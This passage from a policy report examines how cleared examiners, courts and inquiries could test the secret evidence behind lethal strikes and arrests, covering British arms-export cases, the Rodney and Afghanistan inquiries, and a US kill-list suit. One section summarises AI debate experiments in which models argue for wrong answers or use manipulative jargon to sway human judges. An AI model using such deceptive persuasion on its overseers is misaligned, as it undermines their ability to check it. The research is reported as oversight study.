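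Vladeck also worried about the pressure on the judge, who might feel responsible for many deaths after a wrong refusal and would hear nobody argue for the target. The judge would probably approve doubtful cases, and the approval would make the killing look more legitimate than it was. Vladeck preferred to let the families of people killed unlawfully sue afterwards for one dollar, with security-cleared lawyers to read the evidence. That would remove the time pressure, but it could only deter future mistakes.

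Any cleared examiner with a veto, whether or not they are a judge, would face the pressure Vladeck described. Examiners will learn of their mistake if they stop a strike on a real bomber, but may never learn of it if they allow a strike on the wrong man.

### Katyal's internal tribunal

Neal Katyal, who had been the government's acting chief advocate before the Supreme Court, proposed a "national security court" within the executive branch, with no judges. In Goldsmith's summary, expert lawyers would argue both sides, a panel of the president's most senior security advisers would give a written decision, and the congressional intelligence committees would receive it for review. The president could override the panel.

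This would provide someone whose job is to argue against the action, which neither the double lock nor the usual FISA hearing does. The panel could refuse a request from the CIA or the Pentagon, but it could not overrule the president, and its members would owe their jobs to him.

Goldsmith thought Katyal contradicted himself by saying that targeting decisions moved too fast for judges without explaining why they would leave time for two sets of lawyers and a panel. Goldsmith also thought the tribunal would differ little from the existing process, in which lawyers from several departments already challenged each other.

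Johnson's experience suggests that the formality might be worth more than Goldsmith allowed. He recalled that Harold Koh, a human rights scholar who served as the State Department's legal adviser, had made him and his colleagues "work a lot harder". Koh had returned to Yale by the time of the speech, and Johnson trusted the president and the Senate to choose good successors. Katyal's tribunal, however, would have an opposing lawyer no matter who held those posts.

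President Obama said in May 2013 that he had asked officials to consider a special court and an independent board inside the executive. He thought the court raised serious constitutional issues and the board might add bureaucracy without winning public confidence. Congress created neither. Gonzales (2015), in *Drones*, later used Supreme Court decisions on enemy combatants to propose further safeguards for Americans on target lists. Alberto Gonzales had been attorney general under George W. Bush, so support for more safeguards was not limited to critics of the drone programme.

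List review would leave one serious gap. Suppose a judge reads the whole file in January and correctly decides that a man is a fighter. The man sells his phone in March, and in April the software finds it in a crowded street. The judge's decision about the man is still sound, but the buyer is now in danger. Chesney recognised that a review at stage two could catch mistakes of identity, but rejected it because there would be too little time.

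## Reviews of lethal force that rested on secret evidence

Neither Britain nor the United States created a court to approve killings, so judges have mostly encountered secret evidence about lethal force in other ways. Campaigners have challenged arms sales, inquiries have investigated deaths, and two journalists have sued because they thought they were on an American target list. No judge in these cases read a target's file before a strike, but the cases show what happens when someone tries to test the secret reasons for using force or supplying weapons.

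### Arms for the war in Yemen

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen, partly with British weapons. British policy was to refuse an export licence if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the arms in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the law of war. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, went to court in December 2015 to stop the sales.

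CAAT had hundreds of pages of public evidence from the United Nations, charities and the press. In August 2016, for example, a coalition aircraft bombed a car beside Abs Hospital. Saudi-led investigators said the crew had followed the car from a gathering of Houthi leaders and could not tell that the building was a hospital. A UN panel concluded that the car was civilian and was bringing in the wounded. In October 2016, two guided bombs hit a funeral in Sana'a, killing 132 people by the UN's count.

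The government kept secret much of its evidence about how it had assessed such attacks and what it had learned from the Saudis. The judges and CAAT's special advocates read this material. In 2017 the High Court dismissed the claim, and The Independent reported that the closed evidence appeared to have been crucial. The judges accepted that the public evidence of serious violations was substantial, but they thought the government knew more. They also thought a court should be especially cautious about overturning a decision that ministers had found finely balanced.

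On appeal, Martin Chamberlain, then CAAT's barrister, concentrated on whether past incidents had breached international humanitarian law (IHL), a question officials had not tried to answer. The Ministry of Defence recorded alleged violations in a database called the Tracker. CAAT's special advocates pointed out, in a submission that CAAT could read, that the first version had a column headed "IHL breach?". Nobody had ever filled it in, and officials removed it from later versions.

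The High Court had seen nothing significant in the government's failure to assess whether Saudi forces had broken humanitarian law in past incidents, but Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade*, disagreed. The government was relying on British training for Saudi forces and on Saudi promises to do better, and it could not know whether either was working unless it asked whether the violations had continued. The judges accepted that officials would not be able to reach a view on every incident, but said that "at least the attempt had to be made".

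The closed evidence helped both sides. It suggested that in early 2016 officials had either decided to stop assessing past violations or gradually stopped without deciding to, and no document explained why. It also contained examples of such assessments in similar contexts, which made it hard for the government to argue that they were impractical. But it persuaded the judges that analysts had taken the allegations seriously and had not wrongly dismissed the evidence from charities and the UN. Etherton and colleagues observed that outside investigators could often establish what had happened, while the government's information might help to explain why. For example, a charity could count the casualties at Abs Hospital, but only the coalition knew what the aircrew thought they were following.

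Ouseley thought closed material made this win possible. His review for the Ministry of Justice records that ministers made a similar argument for the 2013 Act, saying that public interest immunity can remove evidence that would have helped a claimant. This is plausible, but the most memorable fact in the case, the empty column, was in an open document. Without a closed procedure, the government also could not have used the secret evidence that helped it win in 2017. It is safest to conclude that closed material strengthened an argument CAAT could already make in public.

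The court could decide only whether the minister had acted lawfully, so it sent the decision back to the department. Existing licences stayed in force, but the government stopped issuing new ones for Saudi Arabia and its coalition partners, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade. In July 2020 Liz Truss, by then the minister, announced that officials had assessed the allegations. She concluded that the possible violations were "isolated incidents", and licensing resumed.

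CAAT sued again, and said in its *Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2023) that some of the secret material had become open, but that the special advocates would have to make much of its detailed case in closed session. CAAT reports in *Arms trade campaigners defiant after disappointing High Court judgment* that the High Court dismissed the claim in June 2023 because it did not find the new decision irrational.

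The first win still held up new licences for about a year and forced officials to answer a question they had avoided. But judges who ask only whether a minister followed a rational process can do much less once the minister has followed one, even if the claimant thinks the resulting answer is wrong.

### F-35 parts for Israel

In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for arms that Israel might use in Gaza, after the Foreign Secretary concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war. The government exempted parts for the F-35 combat aircraft unless it could tell they were going to Israel. Britain supplies these parts to an international programme, and Israel can draw on the programme's shared pool of spares. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

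By this time a government unit was gathering reports about Gaza and analysing whether the law of war might have been broken, the question that had disappeared from the Tracker. The unit had little reliable information about specific incidents. Al-Haq did not need a secret file to prove that there was a clear risk of serious violations, because the government accepted that there was. Perhaps for the same reason, the case did little to test the unit's work. In January 2025 Chamberlain, by then a judge, refused to let Al-Haq argue that the government's method of assessing the risk was wrong.

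Males and Steyn (2025) explain in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* that the closed evidence mainly concerned whether Britain could keep its parts out of Israeli aircraft without leaving the F-35 programme. Al-Haq thought Britain could tell the people running the spares pool not to send British parts to Israel. Whether it could depended on an agreement between the partner countries that the government had not disclosed, so Al-Haq left the argument to its special advocates, Tim Buley, Dominic Lewis and Rachel Toney.

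At a one-afternoon closed hearing, Buley accepted that the agreement did not let Britain impose such a ban alone. The judges revealed this in their open judgment and called the concession "sensible, indeed inevitable". An ordinary barrister would normally consult the client before giving up a point, but Buley could not discuss the secret agreement with Al-Haq, which has to trust that he and the judges read it correctly. He was probably right to concede, because an advocate who fights a hopeless point wastes time and loses credibility. The judges also relied on closed evidence to reject Al-Haq's alternative suggestion that Britain should have tried to persuade its partners, which they thought had no realistic chance of success.

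Al-Haq also complained that ministers had examined the harm of suspending exports much more closely than the harm of continuing them. Males and Steyn confirmed that the closed evidence contained no further estimate of how likely or how grave Israeli violations would be. That was useful to Al-Haq because a claimant may otherwise suspect that the missing analysis exists in secret. But the judges held that ministers could rationally think such an estimate would not change their minds, given the consequences of leaving the programme. Outsiders will find that reasoning hard to assess, because the fuller account of those consequences was secret and nobody had made the estimate.

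The closed evidence was therefore important to one part of the case, but Al-Haq had larger problems with its argument that the exports broke several treaties, including the Genocide Convention. The judges dealt with that argument entirely in open. They held that the treaty questions were not for a British court to decide and that the choice belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament. The Court of Appeal (2025) refused permission to appeal in November. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v SSBT*, wrote that he had read the closed judgment and that it did not affect the issues before him.

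### The death of Azelle Rodney

In both arms cases, the British minister approved an export and somebody else later chose what to bomb. The death of Azelle Rodney involved a much shorter chain of decisions. On 30 April 2005 police in north London stopped a car because they had intelligence that the men inside had machine guns and planned to rob drug dealers. A marksman known as E7 fired eight shots in about two seconds at Rodney, who was 24 and sitting in the back. Police found three guns in the car, but no machine gun.

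In England a coroner normally investigates a death like this at a public inquest, often with a jury. In 2007 the coroner decided he could not hold a full inquest because the police had blacked out large parts of their evidence, and the law on intercepted communications prevented him from seeing the blacked-out parts. A special advocate would not have solved this, because the coroner himself could not read the material. Ministers twice asked Parliament to allow secret inquests without juries, but dropped the idea after strong opposition.

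The government instead ordered a public inquiry in 2010, because the law allowed an inquiry's chair to read intercepted material. Sir Christopher Holland, a retired High Court judge, reported in July 2013 that E7 had no lawful justification for the shooting. E7 said Rodney had ducked down and come up again as if he had picked up a gun. Holland rejected this account, drawing on eyewitnesses, forensic evidence and a video that another officer had filmed from a following car. He also criticised how the police had planned the stop.

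Prosecutors later charged E7, by then publicly known as Anthony Long, with murder, and a jury acquitted him in 2015. The acquittal does not show that Holland was wrong, since a criminal jury has to be sure of guilt to convict. Holland's finding does not make Long a murderer either, because an inquiry cannot convict anyone.

The police expected machine guns because of the intelligence. But what E7 saw through the car window could not be established from it, and most of the evidence on that question had never been secret. Rodney's family still waited eight years for an answer, largely because the intelligence was secret.

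### Killings in Afghanistan

The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan is investigating whether British forces killed people unlawfully on raids intended to detain suspects between mid-2010 and mid-2013. The raids include one in February 2011 and one in October 2012, each of which left four Afghans dead. The inquiry is also examining whether earlier investigations were adequate. Its chair, Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, was one of the two judges who dismissed CAAT's first claim in 2017. He can make findings of fact but cannot decide whether anyone is criminally or civilly liable.

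The bereaved families and their lawyers cannot attend any of the closed hearings. In June 2025 Haddon-Cave approved a more restricted kind, called "Green" hearings, for witnesses with evidence about possible misconduct by British special forces. Farbey describes these arrangements in her judgment on the former officer known as Witness IIA126. She records that the inquiry expected witnesses to allege that someone was shot in the head while asleep. The inquiry has not made this finding, and by August 2026 it had not reported.

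Only essential inquiry staff, about ten senior civilians from the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's legal advisers were allowed access to the evidence. Closed procedures usually keep evidence from an outsider while the state sees all of it, but here the chair was also keeping it from soldiers, including those it might implicate. He found a risk of serious harm to the witnesses and to national security, and thought the restrictions were needed to ensure that the witnesses gave evidence. In March 2026 he ruled that he could, in principle, exclude even the Defence Secretary.

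The drawback of the Green hearings is that nobody there represented the families or the officers. Witness IIA126 fears that the inquiry will criticise him because of evidence he has never seen, and that a prosecution might follow. He began his court challenge in early July 2025, after the Green hearings had started, and they finished by early August. The special advocates in his case are there to argue about whether the chair acted fairly, and they did not question the Green witnesses.

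His case also provides a small test of an argument from the debates over the 2013 Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had wanted judges to weigh secrecy against fairness, which the Act does not allow for national security material. But some of the inquiry's material was sensitive for other reasons and fell under a separate common law procedure that does allow weighing, and Farbey did the weighing herself. In a 2012 case about the Rodney inquiry, a judge had said that courts should respect an inquiry chair's view of what to disclose. Farbey was willing to give Haddon-Cave's views appropriate respect, but not to let him decide what made her own proceedings fair. She still ordered no disclosure beyond what the special advocates had already obtained by agreement. One case proves little, but a judge who is free to weigh fairness may keep as much secret as one who is not.

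She thought the special advocates could manage without detailed instructions from the officer because his claim is about fair procedure. She also relied on the duty of the inquiry's own lawyers not to mislead the court. Her reasoning seems reasonable for a dispute about who should have been in the room. It would be much weaker in a dispute about what happened on a raid, because the people who were there might know facts that the lawyers did not.

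### Two journalists and an alleged kill list

In March 2017, the journalists Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem filed suit in Washington against President Trump and other officials, claiming that the United States had put them on a "kill list". They wanted the court to act before anyone died. Zaidan, a citizen of Syria and Pakistan, had run Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad. Kareem, an American, reported from rebel-held parts of Syria.

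Zaidan's claim rested largely on SKYNET, an NSA program described in slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. It searched Pakistani phone metadata (records of who called whom, when and from where) for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. In 2015 The Intercept published slides that used Zaidan as an example of a high scorer and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work gave him reasons to travel to meet militants and to call people who knew them, so his phone records could well have looked like a courier's.

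As in the colonel's case, a low error rate could still mean many false alarms. In one test, the model was set to miss half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary users, which would be about 99,000 innocent people among 55 million phone users. A better version wrongly flagged 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. The designers had only seven known couriers to train and test the model on, so it was hard to know how well it would find others. These were test results, and the slides did not establish that the government killed people because of their SKYNET scores, or that anyone had put Zaidan on a list of targets.

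Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria in 2016, including at least one by a drone, and inferred from these strikes that the Americans were aiming at him.

In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer, who had also served on the FISA Court, dismissed Zaidan's claim because she thought it speculative to infer from the SKYNET slides that he was on a kill list. But she let part of Kareem's claim continue because, as an American citizen, he could ask a court to protect his right to due process before his government killed him. A judge must assume at that stage that plausible allegations are true, and she did not find that Kareem was on a list or that an American had fired at him.

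The government then claimed the state secrets privilege, an American rule that keeps evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The privilege resembles public interest immunity, but it can also end a case that cannot proceed without the evidence. Officials refused to confirm or deny whether Kareem was a target. In September 2019, after considering the government's secret explanation without Kareem's lawyers, Collyer accepted the claim and dismissed the case, by then called *Kareem v Haspel*.

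Kareem appealed. In January 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the case dismissed because he lacked standing, meaning an injury or threat that entitled him to sue. It held that he had not plausibly alleged that the United States had carried out the five attacks or aimed them at him, since several armed forces were bombing that part of Syria. The court did not decide whether Collyer was right about state secrets.

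The appeals court had a point, because surviving several bombings in a war zone is weak evidence of being targeted. But any better evidence was probably in the government's files, and Kareem could get those only by first showing that he had a case. A British-style closed procedure might have helped in the 2019 dispute, because a special advocate could have read the government's evidence and argued about it. Even so, the procedure might not have overcome the appeals court's objection, and the judgment might not have told Kareem whether he was a target.

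### What review can correct

| Case | What was withheld | Who could read it | What they could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAT | Evidence on how the government assessed Saudi conduct | Judges and special advocates | Whether the licensing decision was lawful | A win in 2019 and a loss in 2023 |
| Al-Haq | The F-35 agreement and evidence about dealings with partners | Judges and special advocates | Whether the exemption was lawful | Claim rejected |
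| Rodney | Intelligence behind the police stop | The inquiry's chair, but not the coroner | The facts, but not criminal guilt | Shooting found unjustified, then a murder acquittal |
| Afghanistan | Green witnesses' evidence | The chair, essential staff and a few ministry officials and lawyers | The facts, but not liability | No report by August 2026 |
| Kareem | Whether he was a target | The trial judge, for the government's secret explanation | Whether the case could continue | Dismissed without an answer |

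Review after the event has one advantage over approval beforehand: the reviewer can know how things turned out. Holland knew there was no machine gun in Rodney's car, and investigators could visit Abs Hospital and speak to witnesses. Such evidence often comes from outside the secret file and can show that the file was wrong, whereas an approver like the colonel may have only the file.

A later review can also correct how officials make their next decision. The CAAT ruling did this when it required the government to assess past violations. A targeting unit could similarly learn from a review that it had never checked whether its "corroborated" strikes hit the right people, and start checking. But a court needs some record to work from. In CAAT, the judges could trace what happened to the question about violations only because earlier versions of the Tracker survived, and they still never learned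 why officials stopped asking it.

Reviews are much worse at correcting the decision that prompted them. The CAAT ruling came almost three years after the funeral bombing, and the Afghanistan inquiry is still examining a raid from February 2011. Memories and records deteriorate in the meantime. Families may eventually get an explanation, an apology or money, and an unlawful killing may lead to a prosecution, but none of this helps the person who died. Kareem, who was alive and asking for a hearing, had the most to gain of any claimant from an early review, but no court ever examined whether there was a good reason to kill him.

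## How cleared examiners could test secret inputs before force is approved

In a closed material procedure, the judge who decides the case can read the secret evidence. The colonel has to decide on a strike knowing only roughly as much of the secret evidence behind it as an excluded party would. The man on her screen is worse off still, because he does not know that anyone is considering a strike and nobody represents him.

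When a special advocate tells a judge that a translation is doubtful, the judge can look at the translation, but the colonel would have to take the examiner's word for it, or the agency's. The examiner also could not give the target a gist of the evidence and ask for his response, because the warning would let him escape the strike. Facts missing from the agencies' records, such as the sale of the phone, would therefore usually stay hidden. This is less of a problem with raids and arrests, because the person is normally alive afterwards to explain.

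### Existing proposals and advisers

The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a related problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). According to Lawfare, the outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner one is an AI system that even its creators may not fully understand. Patel (2025) summarizes Deeks's proposals in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Congress would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security by law and ban AI from nuclear command and control. The government would have to report on such high-risk systems, much as it now reports on covert action, and notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI. Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert oversight board inside the executive branch, with access to classified information.

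These proposals would mostly help outsiders understand and control AI systems in general. They would not give the colonel an examiner before she decided. Patel sees a similar difficulty with the notification rule, which depends on having separate, identifiable actions to report, because a battlefield system may run day and night. But the expert board could plausibly employ examiners. Deeks also expects that when the government relies on an AI system to justify surveillance, the FISA Court will ask what data the system learned from and how often it is wrong. Patel doubts that the court would ask unless Congress required the disclosure. An examiner would need to ask the same questions about the model that scored the man.

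In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to appoint a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how new technology affects surveillance powers and how to use those powers less intrusively. Its members can demand documents from the agencies. The panel cannot refuse a warrant and does not check each application, but the Commissioner can consult it when an agency's technical claim sounds odd. A lawyer examining a targeting file would need similar technical help.

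Armies have internal critics, known as red teams. American doctrine, as cited by the Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's watchdog, defines a red team as an independent group that explores alternatives to a plan, including from the enemy's point of view. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to help prevent the misidentification of targets. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put red team analysts into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War (2026).

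Support for red teams has been erratic. An article in War on the Rocks says the US Army founded a school for them in 2004 and closed it in 2021. The Army reopened it in 2023, and the Stimson Center's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* found that the Pentagon had placed red team staff at its regional and other major commands. But the Army later stopped paying for the instructors, and the Inspector General reported in May 2026 that military officials were talking to a university about replacement training. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. The Pentagon says it still complies with the law on civilian harm and expects to finish reviewing its policy by the end of 2026.

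A red team can also be too close to the people it criticises. *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, recommends staffing red teams with officers and civilian experts from inside the department. Insiders know where to look and can start work at once, but the commander whose plan they criticise may be able to ignore them or send them back to their old jobs.

The Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American officers, had not set a standard level of confidence for identifying a target, a gap that would affect any examiner. The Joint Staff replied that the 2022 plan had required only common terminology. Without a standard, two commanders could receive the same assessment and one could strike while the other waited.

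### Clearing the approver, warning the approver or requiring consent

The simplest design would let the approver read the file. The colonel already has a clearance, so the agencies would mainly have to accept that she needs to know. She could see for herself, without relying on a summary, that one agency pays the informer for each name. This is attractive for a small number of planned strikes. But the colonel is not a linguist or a statistician, and she would hear no one argue against the recommendation. The agencies would also have to reveal their sources to every officer who approves strikes, which they would understandably resist.

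Alternatively, a cleared examiner could read the file and give the approver a gist and a list of objections. The approver still decides. Fewer people learn the secrets, and the examiner can be someone who knows how targeting models go wrong. But the approver has to understand an objection she cannot check and act on it, possibly against the advice of her own staff.

The strictest design would require the examiner's consent as well as the approver's, much as the double lock requires a judge's approval for a British surveillance warrant. The colonel could no longer ignore a warning. But each might sign because the other had, and an examiner who feared blame for stopping a good strike might let doubtful ones through. An examiner would also know little about the military situation, such as how many soldiers were in danger. The examiner's consent should therefore cover only whether the evidence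 supports the claim about the target. The commander should remain responsible for deciding whether the attack is wise or proportionate.

The colonel could both read the file and have an examiner, which would be better than either alone if there were time. When there isn't, warnings seem suitable for most decisions, with consent reserved for planned strikes on named people. Those strikes leave the most time for review, and nobody can correct a mistaken one afterwards.

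### Whether warnings help someone who cannot read the file

Researchers have studied a similar question, whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One suggestion is to have two systems argue in front of a human judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In some trials, two AI models that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In others, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People chose correctly 88% of the time after hearing two models, 78% after hearing one and 60% with no help. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% of similarly hard questions right, so hearing two informed models worked almost as well as having the text. Letting people question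 the models did not improve their accuracy.

The judges' confidence also gave some indication of whether they were right. For one form of the debate, Khan and colleagues set aside the answers people had given with less than 75% confidence. About two-thirds of the answers remained, and 94% of those were right. An approver who still feels unsure after reading the objections therefore has some reason to wait.

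But these judges could read quotations from the story, while the colonel cannot read quotations from a classified intercept. A computer program checked each quotation the models used, and Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only those that passed. They warn that without this check, a model could invent a different story to support the wrong answer. The stories also contained the right answer, but an intelligence file may be false.

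Later experiments have found smaller benefits, although human judges have usually done better with two arguers than with one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people's judgement of factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after advice from one model. Most worryingly, when people began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 49.3% of cases. An approver who hears only the agency's recommendation is in a similar position whenever that recommendation is wrong.

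*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 human judgments on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not raise it. Even 57.6% is not much better than choosing at random between two answers. The debaters had no text that the judges could not see, and earlier research had found that debate helps more reliably when they do. Results for AI judges were mixed, so the experiment offers little support for replacing the human approver with a weaker AI model.

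A skilful arguer can also mislead the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about detective stories they had not seen. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues tested only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon might do less harm.

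*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes debates with hidden texts and AI judges, in which the instructions that won the most debates were repeatedly selected and rewritten. Reassuringly, more persuasive instructions generally went with more accurate verdicts, but in one run the deceptive instructions overtook the rational ones near the end. Examiners and agencies would argue before the same approvers for years, and both might gradually learn what persuades them.

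A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges mark answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic that could agree with the answer. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In three of the five pairs of models, the judge approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

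That last result is a problem for the colonel, because she could not check a criticism of a file she cannot open. None of these experiments involved military officers, secret summaries or decisions about force, so their percentages should not go into a plan for a targeting unit. The experiments do suggest that one well-informed objection is worth having, and that the approver needs some independent confirmation of what the objection is based on.

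### A procedure for one recommendation

No army or police force is known to use the procedure below. It was devised for this report, though several parts come from the courts and experiments already described.

A review would start whenever a recommendation relied on evidence that the approver could not read and the action could kill someone or deprive them of their liberty. A test like the FISA Court's, which looks for a new legal question, could miss many of these cases. The targeting software should send the file to the examiners automatically, so that the unit that wants the strike cannot choose which files they see. If there are too many to review, examiners could start with recommendations that depend on one source, old location data or an untested version of the model. They should also review a random sample of the rest, or units would soon learn to write files that avoid review.

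The software would then save a copy of everything behind the recommendation. In the colonel's case, this would include the recordings and translations, the informer's history and payments, the data used to calculate the score, and a list of the records the agencies had searched. Staff could add dated information later but could not delete anything. If a statement came from someone's memory, the file would have to name that person, a lesson from MI5's false evidence about Agent X. Examiners would also need to be able to search the agencies' own records.

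The examiner would ask five main questions:

1. **Are the sources independent?** The model may already have counted the informer's report.
2. **How old is the information?** The date that matters is when someone last saw the man with the phone, which may be long before an analyst wrote it down.
3. **What else could explain the evidence?** Journalists, drivers and relatives may all have good reasons to call members of an armed group.
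4. **Which version of the model produced the score, and what errors have its testers found?** A model that works in one city may do badly in another, where people share phones more often.
5. **What did the agency not look for?** If nobody checked whether the phone had changed hands, the file will contain no sign that it had.

Statisticians could test each version of the model once and give the examiners a short list of its faults. Otherwise every examiner would have to find those faults under pressure, and most would not have the training to do it.

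The approver would receive a single page. For the man in the colonel's case, it might read:

- The score already includes the informer's report, so the report does not corroborate it.
- The last observation of the man with this phone is eleven months old.
- The examiner could not exclude a new owner.
- A recent photograph of the person carrying the phone would help to settle this.

The page should not include the examiner's own overall score, because that would give the colonel a second unexplained number. A fixed format would also leave less room for the jargon and padding that influenced people in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Before the colonel received the page, a cleared records officer who worked for neither the agency nor the examiner would compare each factual statement with the saved file. This would do part of what the quotation checker did for Khan and colleagues. The colonel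 would then know that neither side had invented the statements on the page, although the file itself could still be wrong.

British courts can spend years deciding what to put in a gist, so the agencies and examiners would have to agree on most of the wording in advance. A standard sentence such as "the corroborating report is not independent" reveals very little about the informer. If an agency still refused to let the colonel see an objection, the best solution would be the rule in the Justice and Security Act 2013, under which the agency could keep its secret but could not rely on the disputed evidence. The words "corroborated by human source" would disappear from her screen, and analysts would recalculate the score without the report.

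### Disagreements and emergencies

Examiners should be free to say that they have found nothing wrong. If they had to object to everything, approvers would reasonably stop listening.

If an examiner objects and the approver still wants to proceed, the approver should have to write down why. An objection about the target's identity should go to a more senior officer outside the unit, who would also see the agency's answer. If the examiner's consent is required, the agency could ask for a second examiner, who should read the file before learning what the first one thought. Carro and colleagues give some reason for this precaution. They had panels of similar judges discuss a question and found that a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one.

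A named senior official might have the power to overrule an examiner's objection in writing, sending a copy directly to the auditors. Without this power, one stubborn examiner could block a sound operation indefinitely. But if nobody has resolved the objection before the opportunity passes, the strike should not go ahead.

The commander could act without a review only in an emergency in which waiting would probably cost lives. The software would still save the file, and the commander would have to record the reason. Within a few days, auditors would check whether the danger was real and what the evidence had supported at the time. They would also try to find out who was hit, which would require information from outside the file, including video of the strike and, where possible, accounts from witnesses and relatives.

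The auditors should be separate from the examiners, so that they aren't judging their own colleagues. They could work for a board like the one Deeks suggests, or for a judge-led body like the one that oversees British surveillance. They should also check a random sample of ordinary approvals and refusals, and publish how often each command claims an emergency. A command that calls half its strikes emergencies should lose the power to skip the review until it can explain why. Both auditors and examiners would need protection from an agency that could threaten their clearances, as MI6 lawyers considered doing to one of al-Libi's special advocates.

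### How many mistakes a review might catch

The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose that a targeting unit produces 100 recommendations a day and that 10 of them are flawed. In six of the 10, a careful reader could find the flaw in the file. The other four depend on facts that nobody recorded. Examiners spot half of the visible flaws, which is three, and approvers heed 80% of their warnings. On average the review stops:

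10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 flawed recommendations

The remaining 7.6 cases go ahead. Training the examiners until they never miss a visible flaw would raise the number stopped only to 4.8, because approvers would still ignore some warnings and the flaws in the other four cases would still not show in the file.

| Change to the invented figures | Flawed recommendations stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|
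| None | 2.4 |
| The examiner's consent is required, so nobody can ignore a warning | 3.0 |
| Examiners can search agency records, so 80% of flaws become visible | 3.2 |
| Examiners spot every visible flaw | 4.8 |
| Examiners spot every visible flaw and their consent is required | 6.0 |

With these numbers, access to the agencies' records does slightly more good than a veto. Different assumptions could reverse that, but a designer who has to bargain with the agencies should not trade access for a power that sounds more impressive.

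Examiners would also object to some sound recommendations. If they objected to five of the 90, approvers who heeded 80% of warnings would stop four sound actions along with the 2.4 flawed ones. Often the only result would be another day of surveillance, but sometimes a real attacker would get away and kill people. Anyone arguing for a review has to count those deaths too.

The larger obstacle is staff. If each file takes three hours, an examiner who can do six hours of careful reading a day gets through two. Reviewing 100 files a day therefore takes 50 examiners on duty, plus more to cover weekends and holidays. For comparison, British judges dealt with roughly 17 applications a day for interception and hacking warrants in 2024.

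Each examiner would stop more flawed recommendations, on average, if the unit reviewed only the riskiest files. If the 20 riskiest recommendations contained half of the flawed ones, ten examiners could review those 20 in a day and, with the other figures unchanged, would stop 1.2 flawed recommendations. That is half the benefit with a fifth of the staff. But the unit could learn which files were the riskiest only by auditing some of the others.

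### Target lists, decisions in minutes and engagements in seconds

A planned target list is the easiest case. If officials take weeks to decide whether to add a man's name, they can spare three hours for an examiner to read his file, so requiring the examiner's consent is realistic. But approval of a name should not automatically extend to any phone, car or house the software later connects with it. Each connection would need its own evidence and an expiry date. If the last sighting of the man with his phone is too old, the system should send the file back before anyone uses the phone to find him.

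Many police raids and arrests also leave hours or days for review. If police must arrest someone immediately, the examiner can continue reviewing the secret evidence while the suspect is in custody. The suspect can respond to a gist of that evidence, and an innocent explanation can still lead to release.

The colonel has only minutes, so a three-hour review would have to happen earlier or not at all. Examiners could check regular informers, common data sources and each version of the model in advance. An examiner on duty would then need to check only what was new, such as the phone's location and whether the informer's report was independent of the score. At ten minutes each, 100 checks would take about 17 hours, enough work for three examiners, but a real unit would need more because requests arrive at night and in bursts.

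A quick check would also miss more. If examiners spotted only 20% of the visible flaws in ten minutes, they would stop about one of the 10 flawed recommendations. This might still be worth doing, but the colonel should know which kind of review she is getting. If her screen showed only "examined", she could trust a ten-minute check more than she should.

Nobody can examine a file when a weapon must respond within seconds, as when a ship's defences shoot at an incoming missile, so the examiner would have to test the system before a commander switched it on. The examiner would ask what it can attack, where and for how long, how often it has made mistakes in similar conditions, and how quickly a person can turn it off. Afterwards, auditors could compare its records with what it hit.

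Advance testing can work reasonably well for missiles, which look and move very differently from most other things in the sky. It would work badly for a weapon that chose individual people based on secret intelligence. A test might show how often the weapon matched a face or a phone correctly, but not whether the informer who named a particular man was lying. For an examiner to check that, the commander would have to limit the weapon to names that someone had already reviewed, or make it wait for a person to decide.
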